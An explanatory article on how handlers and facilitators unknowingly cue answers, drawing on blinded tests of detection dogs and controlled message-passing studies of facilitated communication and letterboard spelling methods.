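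The scoring was based mainly on the dog's first sustained choice of direction. Volmary defends this by arguing that accurately following the wrong person's trail is useless as evidence. Dogs could look briefly down other paths without penalty, but a dog that kept changing its mind was not counted as correct, even if a patient handler might eventually have worked out the right direction. This criterion does not seem to have been the main problem, since searches in the second task ended with the dog finding the correct person in 9% of trials and a wrong person in 19%.

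It is less clear what the dogs were doing instead. When the handler had drawn the absent person's sock, only 11% of the dogs correctly declined to follow anyone. Some dogs walked routes that were on the study's plans but that no runner had used that day. Volmary considers these "ghost trails" a likely result of cues and expectations. That is possible, because the coordinator knew all the planned routes but the draw hid which ones were in use. She could have steered a team down an unused route without being able to steer it down the right one. But these may also have been natural routes for a dog and handler to take across the site.

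Volmary did not run the same teams with handlers who knew the right trail, a comparison Pfungst made with Hans. Without it, the mantrailing results show that these teams could not do the task blind, but not that cues explained their successes elsewhere. The results also do not apply to dogs that search for drugs or explosives, as Volmary explicitly says. Those dogs have a simpler job because the target smell stays the same from one search to the next.

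### Bomb dogs that failed a single-blind test

A team can also fail when the evaluator knows every answer. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, gave 56 working teams the tests in Standard 092 at an office building, a university and a prison. The teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage for six explosives. They also searched more realistic scenes, such as a group of people with bags, where one bag held a pressure cooker with traces of explosive. The two evaluators at each search knew the number and positions of the targets, but the handlers knew neither.

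None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day reached the pass mark. The best found 88% of the targets with a false-alert rate of 6%, and only seven others found more than 70%. Fifteen teams found less than 35%.

Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators could have cued the handlers, who could then have cued the dogs. But an evaluator who unwittingly reveals the right box raises the team's score, so if that happened here, the teams would probably have done even worse in a double-blind test. A loss of evaluators' cues cannot explain why the teams failed, because the evaluators could still give cues in this test.

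The dogs may also have lost cues from their handlers. If a handler usually knows where the training targets are, the dog could come to rely on the handler, and a single-blind test takes that help away. This may have contributed to some failures, but it does not explain why results for the same explosive changed so sharply with the packaging and with a day's experience, since the handlers were equally blind throughout. At the first site, where the researchers had taped the parcels shut and filled them with packing material and office supplies, teams found one of the explosives in only 5% of searches on the first day and 67% on the second. At the second site, where the boxes had no tape or extra packing, the figures for that explosive were 70% and 100%. Many handlers at the first site said they did not normally train with closed boxes.

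Limited access to explosives is another likely cause. Four of the six are difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when they take a certification test. Long days and hot weather may also have tired the dogs. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that she did not think the standard was too high, and that handlers needed more support (*New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*).

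These results also show why pass rates from different tests should not be compared. The drug teams passed 72% of their double-blind vehicle searches, while no bomb-dog team passed a certification that was only single-blind. But the bomb dogs had to detect six explosives over many searches and meet the pass mark overall. That difference in difficulty could easily outweigh any effect of blinding, which can only be measured by comparing results within the same test.

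The false alerts suggest that even a strict double-blind test can leave some cues in place. The dogs gave their highest rates of false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers label containers of explosives with marker pens and store explosives in anti-static bags, so some dogs may have learned those smells along with the explosive, or instead of it. One handler in *Insights from the field* warned that a trainer who doesn't wear gloves can become part of the smell the dog looks for. A dog that had learned to look for marker pen could pass a double-blind test if only the targets smelled of it. The remedy is to put the same pen, bag and glove in some of the boxes that hold no explosive.

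## Tests of who writes the messages in facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a technique for people who speak little or not at all, many of whom are autistic or have an intellectual disability. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters on a keyboard or a printed board. Unlike a blind test of a detection dog, which measures whether the team can find something, a blind test of facilitated communication has to establish who wrote the typed message.

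Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication in Australia. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw a demonstration at her centre in Melbourne in 1988. He promoted it in the United States, and Syracuse became a base for training facilitators. Children and adults whom psychologists had assessed as severely disabled appeared to write full sentences, hold conversations and keep up with ordinary school lessons. Biklen suggested that many of them had trouble starting and stopping movements, or finding a particular word on demand, and that this had hidden what they knew.

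In 1991 Biklen and colleagues described 22 people who used facilitated communication. According to *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014), some parents and teachers were suspicious because the writing was so advanced, because people typed only with certain facilitators, and because those facilitators held their wrists or hands.

A mistake about who was writing could do great harm. Education Week (1993) reported at least 22 publicly known cases since 1990 in which typed messages accused a parent or someone else close to the person of sexual abuse, a count that came from the centre in Syracuse that promoted the technique. In one such case, the messages of Betsy Wheaton, an autistic girl of 16, accused her father and brother. In 1992, lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out whether the technique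 was valid. *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes how he showed pictures to Wheaton and her facilitator separately, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones, and asked Wheaton to type what she saw. Whenever the typing correctly named an object, the facilitator had seen that object.

### What the facilitator sees

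Shane's procedure is a message-passing test. The disabled person receives some information that the facilitator lacks, then tries to spell it out with the facilitator's support. Researchers can vary what the facilitator sees:

| The facilitator sees | Typing if the disabled person is the author | Typing if the facilitator is the author |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The right name | A guess or nonsense |
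| The same picture | The right name | The right name |
| A different picture, without knowing that it differs | The right name | The name of the facilitator's picture |

When the facilitator sees no picture and the typed answer is wrong, there could be several reasons. The person may be nervous, unable to find the word, or unable to spell it. Trials in which both people see the same picture serve as a control, like the trials in which Hans's questioner knew the answer. They cannot show who writes the message, but if the pair can name pictures in them, the room and the equipment do not explain their failures in the other conditions.

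The test with different pictures is the most informative because a wrong answer can show who wrote it. Suppose the disabled person sees a shoe, the facilitator sees a hat, and the typed answer is "hat". The disabled person might have been too nervous to type "shoe", but that wouldn't explain how they could name a picture they never saw. Coincidence could explain one such answer, but not ten.

Showing the facilitator a different picture has a drawback, though. A facilitator who has just seen a hat might steer the answer towards "hat", even if the person could have managed "shoe" with a facilitator who had seen nothing. Including trials of both kinds deals with this, since a person with a modest ability should have some success when the facilitator has seen nothing.

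Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018*, call a test double-blind if neither member of the pair knows what the other has seen. This is looser than the strict meaning, because the researcher holding the cards often knows the answer and stays in the room. A cue from the researcher could only help the pair, so this hardly matters when they fail, but it matters a good deal when they pass, because the cue could explain their success.

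### A test by people who expected success

In the summer and autumn of 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using facilitated communication. Three of them trained through Syracuse University and taught their colleagues, and the centre was soon using the technique with 25 autistic people. Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) then tested it, expecting to find at least some objective evidence that the messages were genuine. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website run by critics of the technique, describes the study and quotes from it at length.

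Nine facilitators took part, all firm believers in the technique, with 12 people whom they had seen type at least single words reliably. Nine of the 12 were said to type full sentences or hold long conversations. The facilitators told them that the main purpose was to show others that facilitated communication was real, and all 12 agreed, by typing with a facilitator's help. (The researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.)

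The facilitator and the participant looked at pictures of everyday objects, and a screen kept each from seeing the other's picture. Participants had time beforehand to get used to the room. Sessions were short, with breaks for anyone who seemed restless, and facilitators could encourage participants aloud. In some trials, only the participant saw a picture and typed with support. In others, the participant typed without being touched. In a third kind, both people saw a picture, either the same one or two different ones. Staff unfamiliar with the technique judged the answers.

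In 180 trials, the judges found no clearly correct answer to the participant's picture. That total must exclude the trials in which both people saw the same picture, because Saloviita and colleagues report that the pairs typed the right name only in those trials. Some of the wrong answers were unintelligible, some were real words unrelated to the participant's picture, and others named the picture that only the facilitator had seen.

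Defenders of the technique have objected that autistic people may struggle to find a word under pressure. That could explain a blank or a near miss, but not why the pairs kept typing the name of the facilitator's picture. The pairs also typed plenty of words, including spontaneous remarks between tasks. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that there was clear proof of "what we can only call facilitator control", and that the facilitators had not known they were doing it.

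### Other ways of giving the technique a chance

A test of twelve people at one institution could not show whether facilitated communication worked for anyone else, and other researchers soon ran their own tests. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critics' website, summarises many of them. Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven people with intellectual disabilities and five facilitators. They paired each person with a familiar facilitator in a natural setting, varied how people could answer, and ended a session if someone seemed anxious. They found no valid communication from any of the seven, whatever the form of the answer, and anxiety did not explain the failures.

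Two smaller experiments changed something other than the pictures. Simon, Whitehair and Toll (1996) worked with one person who could not pass a message by facilitated typing but was 100% accurate when handing picture cards to a teacher who did not know the answer. So this person understood the task and was willing to do it, and the problem was the typing. Edelson and colleagues (1998) replaced the facilitator's hand with a mechanical support. All six participants scored above chance with a facilitator, but none could type with the device. If people need only a steady hand, the device should have helped at least one or two of them, though it may have been clumsier than a person.

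Some tests produced messages that may have come from the disabled person. Crews and colleagues (1995) found that six of eight people passed no messages, while two appeared to pass some, though the researchers could not rule out other explanations. Hirshoren and Gregory (1995) collected 192 answers from 22 people and found two that might have been the disabled person's own. Any large set of guesses about everyday words will include a few right answers, so these results are weak evidence of ability. But more trials with the two people in the Crews study would have been worthwhile.

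### Every user in two Finnish schools

Saloviita and colleagues tested every user of facilitated communication they could find in one Finnish city of about 200,000 people, because when researchers choose whom to test, others can object that the technique works for other people. Two schools there used it regularly, with 11 children aged 7 to 15 who had been typing with support for one to three years. Based on the children's messages, school staff considered six of them to be of normal or even superior intelligence.

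To address proponents' complaints about artificial tests, the researchers had the school's own speech therapist, who knew the children, run the sessions without screens, mostly in her usual room. Facilitators, whom the schools had chosen as their most successful, closed their eyes or looked away while the child saw an object, a picture or a written word, then looked back and helped the child type. The researchers counted rough spellings and related words, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife, as correct.

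| Task | What the facilitator knew | Correct or partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | The same object | 63 of 72 |
| Naming an object | Nothing | 1 of 49 |
| Naming a picture | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Copying a written word | The same word | 18 of 28 |
| Copying a written word | A different word | 2 of 72 |

In total, the typed answers were right in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew the answer and in 3 of 190 when the facilitator did not. The three successes are unimpressive. One was "pocketknife", which the same child had typed a moment earlier when looking at a ball. For "a boy eats", another child typed "boy boy" and then "drives". The third child typed "end of writing", then typed the right word, "watch", only after the therapist, who knew the answer, asked him to continue. A watch had also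 been among the objects in an earlier task.

The wrong answers are more informative about who wrote the messages. In the picture-naming task, 13 of the 34 answers contained something that appeared only in the facilitator's pictures. In the description task, the children saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the facilitators were given only the word "sleeps". The answers included "girl sleeps" and "girl sleeps at home", and none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The researchers had designed this task to accommodate people with word-finding problems by accepting any rough description.

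In the copying task, the facilitator's word appeared in 49% of the trials in which the child had seen a different word and in 64% of those in which both had seen the same word. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the gap is only weak evidence that the children were contributing a little.

The idea of a hidden movement problem also doesn't fit most of these children. Working alone, eight of the ten could point to every picture the therapist named, so they could control their pointing. Only two could point to the letters and numbers she named, and the other eight failed every time. Those two could also write short words by themselves, and facilitation made their writing worse. After seeing a teddy bear eating honey, one girl typed nonsense with a facilitator, but on her own she typed the Finnish for "teddy eats honey" with only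 a space missing.

In the last typing task, the facilitators kept their eyes closed while the children tried to type their own names. None succeeded, including a boy who could write his name with a pen. On its own, this result is less convincing than the others, because a facilitator who can't see the keyboard may support the hand badly. But the therapist then quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the rest went on typing on the blank side.

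Eleven children are a small group, and their facilitators had at most a few days of formal training. A proponent could argue that better-trained facilitators would have done better. But the study does show that the schools were wrong about these children, whose families and teachers all considered the technique reliable.

### Why the reviews and the success stories disagree

In *Facilitated communication since 1995*, Mostert (2001) reviewed the studies published after two large 1995 reviews and agreed with their negative conclusions. In *Facilitated communication and authorship*, Schlosser and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence for an international society of communication specialists. They considered only experiments that could show who was writing, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley and colleagues then searched for new work from 2014 to 2018. Of 134 papers,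 18 met their criteria. None of the 18 tested authorship, and 15 were commentaries, of which 14 were critical.

These reviews draw on many of the same experiments, and Schlosser and Hemsley worked on both the 2014 and 2018 reviews, so the three shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Their conclusion is strong because separate teams ran the original experiments and got much the same result, even though some hoped for the opposite.

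Saloviita and colleagues found that every controlled message-passing study published since 1999 had produced evidence against the technique, while every observational study had supported it. Emerson, Grayson and Griffiths (2001) got negative results in controlled trials but claimed in the same paper that their clinical experience supported the technique.

The split makes sense because the facilitator usually knows the answer in an ordinary session. A teacher who supports a child's hand knows the child and the lesson, so the typing will usually be right whoever is responsible for it. This is like a trial in which both people see the same picture. The Finnish researchers saw a hint of this in a pilot test, when they asked children simple questions about their lives. Every child who typed gave their own diagnosis and their mother's name correctly, but only one could give their father's name,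 and none could give their own birthday. The researchers had not checked which of these facts the facilitators knew, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Many observational studies instead analyse the finished text. In 1991, Biklen and colleagues cited unusual phrases, distinctive typing errors and phonetic spellings as signs that the disabled person was the author. But two people with their hands on one keyboard may produce odd text for other reasons, and so may a facilitator who imagines how an autistic child would write. Biklen and colleagues also reported that some people typed facts their facilitators supposedly did not know. This is a better sign, and it would be strong evidence if someone had controlled what the facilitators could have learned, as a message-passing test does.

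Interviews have the same weakness. Hemsley and colleagues found three studies that interviewed people about their experiences through facilitated typing without first testing who was answering. If the facilitators wrote the answers, these studies recorded the facilitators' ideas about disabled people's lives. The facilitators might also have written the consent that the O.D. Heck participants typed, so the researchers asked the participants' guardians as well.

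### The best evidence in favour

*Investigation of authorship in facilitated communication* (Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham, 1996) deserves the most attention from sceptics. It was much larger than the other studies, with 43 students, 31 facilitators and about 3,800 trials. Cardinal and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had failed because they were artificial and gave people too little practice, so they worked in the students' own classrooms and repeated the task over six weeks.

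Each trial followed the same steps:

1. While the facilitator was out of the room, a person called the recorder picked a word at random from a list of 100 common ones. The recorder showed it to the student on a card, said it aloud and explained it.
2. The recorder put the card away, face down, and called in the facilitator.
3. The student tried to spell the word on a letterboard with the facilitator's physical support.
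4. The recorder wrote down the result.

Before and after the six weeks, the students also tried to spell words from memory with the facilitator present but not touching them. At the start, none got more than one word in five right. Cardinal and colleagues concluded that some students could pass accurate information to a facilitator who had not seen the word, and that a lack of practice might explain why others had failed such tests.

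The conclusion about practice seems reasonable, because most message-passing tests took only a few sessions, and a person who has never had to report a word on demand might need longer to learn the task. But the facilitators had access to the list of 100 words, which has become the main criticism of the study. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a series of articles on the critics' website, explains how the list could help. Only one word on it began with K, "key", and only two began with G, "girl" and "green", so a facilitator who remembered the list could finish the word once a finger landed on K. *Facilitated communication since 1995* discounted this study and one other that claimed success under controlled conditions.

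This criticism is correct but incomplete, because knowing the list can't raise the score by itself. Suppose the finger lands on a letter at random, and *n* of the 100 words begin with that letter. The chance that the right word is among them is *n*/100. If the facilitator then picks one of the *n* at random, the chance of getting the right one is 1/*n*. Multiplying the two gives

(*n*/100) × (1/*n*) = 1/100

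whatever the letter. A facilitator who simply guesses is therefore right 1% of the time, with or without help from the first letter. To do much better, the pair needs some information about the particular word on the card.

That information could have come from the student. A student who remembered only that the word started with K would receive credit for spelling "key", which is a real achievement but far from writing sentences. It could also have come from the recorder, who knew the word and stayed in the room while the facilitator called out the student's choices. The recorder could have steered the spelling by relaxing at a correct letter or hesitating over a wrong one, much as Hans's questioners steered the tapping, and the study did not control for this.

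The published results make it hard to choose between these explanations because Cardinal and colleagues reported percentages, not the number of right answers in each condition. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* reports that Cardinal was asked for those numbers by email in 2025 but could not supply them, and said that a lot of data had been left out of the article. He also said that the study was never meant to be about authorship, which is hard to reconcile with its title.

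Cardinal and colleagues also chose not to show facilitators a different word from the one the student saw. They wrote that they were less worried about influence because "the facilitator was not competing with the facilitated communication user". That concern about competition is legitimate, because a facilitator with a definite wrong word in mind might override a weak signal from the student. But without mismatched words, nobody could count how often the facilitator's own idea ended up on the board.

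The study is still better evidence than any collection of typed texts, because the facilitators did not see the card. It would be simple to improve. The facilitators should never see the list, the person who shows the card should leave before the typing begins, and someone else should write down the letters. If some students still spelled the words after six weeks of practice, the case against the technique would need an exception for them.

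### Letterboards without touch

Newer methods avoid holding the person's hand. In the Rapid Prompting Method, which Soma Mukhopadhyay developed for her autistic son Tito, the facilitator holds up a letterboard and keeps prompting while the person points. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with Mukhopadhyay, founded a similar method called Spelling to Communicate. It has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries, according to the Oman Observer. Practitioners say their methods have nothing to do with facilitated communication because they don't touch the speller.

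However, cues can also pass without touch, and nobody was touching Clever Hans when he stopped tapping. In a session that Oman Observer describes, Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapped her thigh beneath the board or leaned toward a letter. Both she and Vosseller accept that the person holding the board can steer the answer. A message-passing test would work here unchanged, because it controls what the facilitator knows.

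Almost no published studies have tested who writes the messages in the Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate and their variants. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate, and Variants* (Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) found no study that could establish who was writing. The review started from 5,856 published studies, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. A 2017 search found 108 studies that mentioned the Rapid Prompting Method, and none of them had tested who was writing.

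In one blinded test, a mother served as facilitator for her son, who spoke very little, and the researchers found no evidence of authentic communication. A journal was about to publish the study in 2018 when the mother withdrew her consent, saying that publication would reveal her identity. The study is weak evidence because it tested only one pair and only a summary is public.

Some people do learn to write and type alone. Tito did, and Mukhopadhyay estimates that around 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have too. Vikram Jaswal, a University of Virginia psychologist who supports further work on these methods, found that five times more nonspeaking autistic teenagers and adults knew the conventions of written language than earlier estimates would predict, according to the university's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak*. These signs of literacy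 are a reason not to assume that a nonspeaking person has nothing to write, but a literate person's letterboard messages could still come from whoever is holding the board.

Jaswal told The Transmitter that the 2026 review was too narrow because it excluded other methods, such as eye-tracking and analysis of movement. Schlosser and colleagues recommend that people not start or continue using the letterboard methods until independent tests have shown that they work. Their review found no results to assess, so it can't show that the methods fail. The case for caution rests on the older technique, which also had devoted facilitators and produced moving messages before anyone tested it.

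No completed blinded test of these methods seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people*, called for more research but not for more message-passing studies. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their article, disagrees about message passing. He thinks some autistic people may benefit from the methods, and that message-passing tests with a large enough group could show which people they work for. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, was running blinded tests of assisted spelling in July 2026.

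## How facilitators guide the typing without knowing it

Most of the facilitators who failed these tests believed they were only steadying someone else's hand. An explanation of their mistake has to cover both how a person can spell out meaningful text without intending to and why the text then seems to come from someone else.

### Movements people don't feel themselves make

People who expect a movement, or just think about it, can make a small version of it without feeling that they have moved. The physiologist William Carpenter named this the ideomotor effect in 1852. A person who hangs a weight from a string, holds the string still and imagines the weight swinging from left to right will often see it start to swing, though their hand seems not to have moved. The same effect moves the pointer on a Ouija board from letter to letter when several people rest their fingers on it.

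A facilitator who thinks of the letter A may drift towards the left of the keyboard, according to *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an article on the critics' website. In 1997 Emiko Kezuka measured the forces between facilitator and typist by joining their fingers with a rod or ribbon. The facilitator tensed when the typist's finger moved away from the expected letter and relaxed when it hovered over that letter. With practice, the typist learned to press when the facilitator relaxed. Kezuka then tried similar arrangements with volunteers who had no disabilities. According to the summary in *Controlled Studies*, touch alone was enough to guide them to the right key, and they became more accurate with practice.

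A typist who responds to these changes in pressure is using a skill, as Hans was, and partly controls the finger's movement. This probably makes the typing more convincing than if the facilitator were pulling a limp hand around the keyboard.

### From a letter to a sentence

Suppose a boy has just been swimming, and his facilitator asks what he did that morning. She has "swimming" in mind, so when his finger wanders near S, she relaxes and he presses it. She then expects W and I, and by the fourth letter hardly any other word is possible. If his finger had landed on P by accident, she might have thought of "pool" and guided him to that. Each letter narrows what she expects next, and so does each finished word. An accidental letter can also change the sentence in a way she had not planned, so the message may surprise even her.

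Some of this guidance can be conscious. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) note in *Clever Hands* that some facilitators say they type the first letters of what they guess the person wants to write, to get them started, or finish a word once its meaning seems clear. Many small decisions like these can produce a long message, and the facilitator may think of them as help.

Wegner and colleagues doubt that the ideomotor effect alone can produce long messages, because ideomotor movements are usually small and brief. They suggest that facilitators type much as anyone else does but lose track of who is typing. On this view, people don't directly know that an action is their own. They infer it from seeing whose body moved, feeling their own muscles, and remembering that they thought of the action just before it happened. When two people share a keyboard, it is hard to see who is moving, and the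 feeling from the muscles is so faint that sight easily overrides it. The facilitator may well have thought of the word before it was typed, but if they believe the other person was thinking of it too, they can't tell from this who typed it.

The two explanations are compatible. The ideomotor effect could explain a nudge towards a particular key, and the confusion about authorship could explain why a whole conversation seems to the facilitator to be somebody else's.

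### Students who answered for someone else

Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, taught the technique to 40 college students with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a woman. The researchers told them she was developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but she was working with the researchers. All 40 produced messages that they attributed at least partly to her, and most attributed every word to her.

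The researchers had also given the students some information, and 89% produced messages that matched it, although the woman did not know most of it and so could not have supplied it. Students whose hands responded more to a pendulum test also tended to produce more in the typing task. This fits the ideomotor explanation but does not prove that the same process created the sentences. Telling students about the controversy over facilitated communication made no difference.

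Wegner and colleagues replaced typing with yes-or-no questions so that they could study separately how people produce an answer and whom they credit with it. They first had 64 Harvard students work without a partner and answer as randomly as possible. Some questions were easy ("Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and others were about obscure facts. Random answers would be right half the time. The students got 82% of the easy questions right and 54% of the hard ones.

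In case some students had not understood what "random" meant, the researchers discussed randomness with another group first and told them to imagine flipping a coin. That group still got 64% of the easy questions right. In a second experiment, some students heard that the most random answers could win $50. The money did not make their answers more random, but it seems to have made them overconfident about how random they had been. They thought they had answered 52% of all the questions correctly, when they had actually answered 64% correctly.

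The next experiments added a partner. A student put two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner rested two fingers on top. Both wore headphones. The student had to sense, from tiny movements, which key the partner wanted to press. But the partner was an accomplice who heard only question numbers and prompts to answer, so did not know the questions. Afterwards the student marked on a line how much of the influence on the answers had come from the partner, when in fact none had.

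| Setting | Easy questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers touching (19 students) | 87% | 36% |
| Fingers touching, after a video supporting the technique | 82% across both video groups | 41% |
| Fingers touching, after a video debunking it | 82% across both video groups | 24% |
| Fingers touching (31 students) | 92% | 43% |
| No touch, only "empathizing" (39 students) | 94% | 32% |

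The high scores are not very surprising, because the students had to answer every question and anyone guessing what another adult would say about a triangle would say yes. The students also gave the partner about a third of the credit, which is more telling. Part of that figure may reflect caution, since zero was at the end of the scale and people may be reluctant to put a mark there. Still, some students reported feeling a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded, and those who had watched the supportive video reported it more strongly.

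The videos changed how much credit students gave the partner, but not how many questions they got right. If the same is true of facilitators, a sceptic may guide the typing as much as a believer does, though the sceptic will suspect it sooner. A test therefore needs a facilitator who doesn't know the answer, even if one who does promises to be careful.

In the first of the partner experiments, 13 of the 19 students thought they had influenced the answers more than their partner had. Burgess's students, who worked with someone they believed could not speak, were much more thoroughly deceived. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but Wegner and colleagues suggest that seeing words appear on a screen may strengthen facilitators' belief because it looks like success. The students who pressed yes and no never found out whether their answers were right.

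### Janyce Boynton's account

Janyce Boynton was the facilitator in Howard Shane's test of Betsy Wheaton, whose typed messages had accused her family of abuse. In The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016), Boynton describes being too busy to notice her own hand. She was holding a conversation, asking and answering questions, and checking whether Wheaton was looking at the keyboard. She quickly stopped being aware of her hand. The movements became more fluid with practice, which made the technique feel as if it was working.

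Boynton had learned facilitated communication at a two-day workshop that consisted mostly of lectures. She practised with other people on the course, not with anyone who had difficulty speaking, and left with a certificate. The trainers told facilitators that typists trusted them for help in speaking out. Boynton says this makes a facilitator feel like the only person the typist trusts, and become overprotective. She also knew that disabled children are at greater risk of abuse, so abuse was already on her mind. When an accusation appeared, she took it as news from Wheaton and became more alarmed, a process she described to The Daily Orange as "a circle".

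Neither laboratory study examined this kind of feedback loop, in which facilitators treat their own words as evidence and form new expectations from them. This loop could explain how a vague worry became a detailed accusation without anyone deliberately inventing it.

The circle broke for Boynton during Shane's test. "The conversation stops in your head," she said. "And it's just you." She gave up the technique soon afterwards.

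Boynton was speaking more than twenty years later, and what she had since learned about the psychology may have affected her memory. Very few other facilitators have spoken publicly about this, so others may have had different experiences. But she had believed in the technique and had good reason to hope the test would vindicate her, and her description fits the experiments well.

In theory, a facilitator only pulls the hand back after each letter, to stop the person typing on impulse. Jim Todd, a psychologist and longtime critic of facilitated communication who has attended workshops, told The Daily Orange that the parents who do exactly this are the ones who say they couldn't make it work. He gave no figures, but if he is right, the people who continue as facilitators will mostly be those who guide the hand.

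### Cues when nobody touches the typist

In the letterboard methods, the typist's finger moves without support, so any cue has to travel by another route. There are several:

- **The board.** An assistant holding it in the air can shift it slightly, bringing the expected letter closer to the finger.
- **The body.** The assistant may lean, nod or gesture. Even with facilitators who were touching the typist, Kezuka noticed heads wavering and eyes stopping near the right answer.
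- **The voice.** Beals (2024), in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, quotes prompts such as "right next door" and "you're almost there". Tone and timing can guide the typist too.
- **The choice of letters.** Somebody decides which touches count, when a word is finished, and when to take the board away and start again.

A facilitator can produce a message by choosing which letters to accept, even if the typist notices no signal. Someone who touches letters at random will eventually touch C, A and T in that order, and a facilitator who calls out only the letters that make sense will read out "cat". A handler who misreads a dog makes a similar mistake.

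A recent example may show this happening. In *The Plastic Letter Board*, jkancir recounts how the journalist Daniel Engber slowed down a video of Woody Brown, whose mother reads his letterboard messages aloud. She said "Without her, there is no me" while his finger appeared to tap "Wdeha brjum". Camera angles can make it hard to see exactly where a finger lands, and one video is not evidence about other facilitators and the people they assist. A touchscreen that recorded every letter would settle such cases. It would not remove the other cues, though a fixed stand would stop the board from moving.

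### Eye movements as evidence of authorship

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) looked for evidence in the typing itself. The study involved nine nonspeaking autistic people, aged 14 to 26, who had been learning to use a letterboard for at least two years. Staff at a training centre had picked them as skilled users. An assistant who knew all nine read each of them a text about either a giant flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, asked 24 questions and held up the board. Glasses with two small cameras recorded what was in front of the typist and where they were looking.

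The typists spelled 83% of their words correctly and typically took about a second to move from one letter to the next. Each produced at least one run of more than 20 correct letters. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them (individuals ranged from 32% to 99%), usually about half a second ahead. Every typist did this more often than in simulations of random looking. *Hidden communicative competence*, an earlier case study of one man who typed with physical support, found a similar pattern, but in much noisier data.

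Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues are unlikely to produce such results. The assistant would have to signal each letter from 26 choices, and the typist would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. They argue that this should be slow and lead to many mistakes and glances at wrong letters. But the correct letter was the first or second thing the typist looked at about 60% of the time. The typists also paused before starting a new word and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

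Critics reply that looking ahead doesn't rule out cueing, because a cue can direct the eyes before the finger. In *A conversation about cueing with someone involved in the Telepathy Tapes*, one critic argues that people respond to unconscious cues within milliseconds, and that a leaning torso and years of practice could be enough. Vyse, in *Of Eye Movements and Autism*, rejects the claim that the study revealed agency. The simulations don't rule out cueing, because they compare the typists' glances with random ones, and cued glances would not be random.

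The argument about 26 choices holds only if the cue alone has to identify each letter. If the cue shows only which quarter of the board to aim for, six or seven letters remain, and a typist who has just touched T and H, and has learned which letters usually follow them, could often pick E. The pauses and fast letter pairs could reflect either person's spelling, because an assistant guiding the finger is also a fluent speller and would probably pause between words and move quickly through familiar pairs.

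This shows that cueing is possible, not that it happened. The study analysed the movements of the typists' eyes and fingers, but not those of the assistant or the board. Critics would have a stronger case if they showed that people can follow unwitting cues from a held board at one letter a second for 20 letters in a row. The typists' speed is hard to explain if every letter needs its own elaborate signal, but less hard to explain if small nudges are enough.

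### Why the researchers did not use a message-passing test

Jaswal and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding the usual test. Speaking children spend years learning to tell adults things the adults don't already know, with constant prompting and feedback. Nonspeaking children miss this training, and their letterboard lessons concentrate on material the assistant knows. Unfamiliar surroundings and anxiety may make the test even harder. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* compares the problem to research in which unsuitable language tests made Black American children appear to lack abilities they showed in other settings.

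These are good reasons to offer practice and a familiar room, but they don't explain why some answers name the picture that only the facilitator saw. Jaswal Lab accepts that such answers show the facilitator's influence.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the study's own results. When asked to name something he was waiting for, one participant spelled "Waiting for my dream girl." If that was his own thought, he was telling the assistant something she might not know, as a message-passing test requires. The researchers could have kept the same room, assistant and eye-tracking glasses, and had someone else ask some of the questions while the assistant wore headphones.

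### A tapping game without an assistant

In *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell (2024) removed the assistant but asked a narrower question, whether 31 autistic teenagers and adults with little or no speech had learned the rules of English spelling. The participants tapped targets on a tablet as each one flashed. In one condition they heard a sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today", and then its letters flashed in order. In others the letters flashed in reverse, or meaningless symbols replaced them.

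On average, participants were tens of milliseconds faster per target when the letters spelled the sentence. They also slowed down at the start of each word and sped up for common pairs of letters, but not when the letters ran backwards. About half of the participants showed the full pattern. Nobody held the tablet or touched the participants, so a cue from an assistant cannot explain these results.

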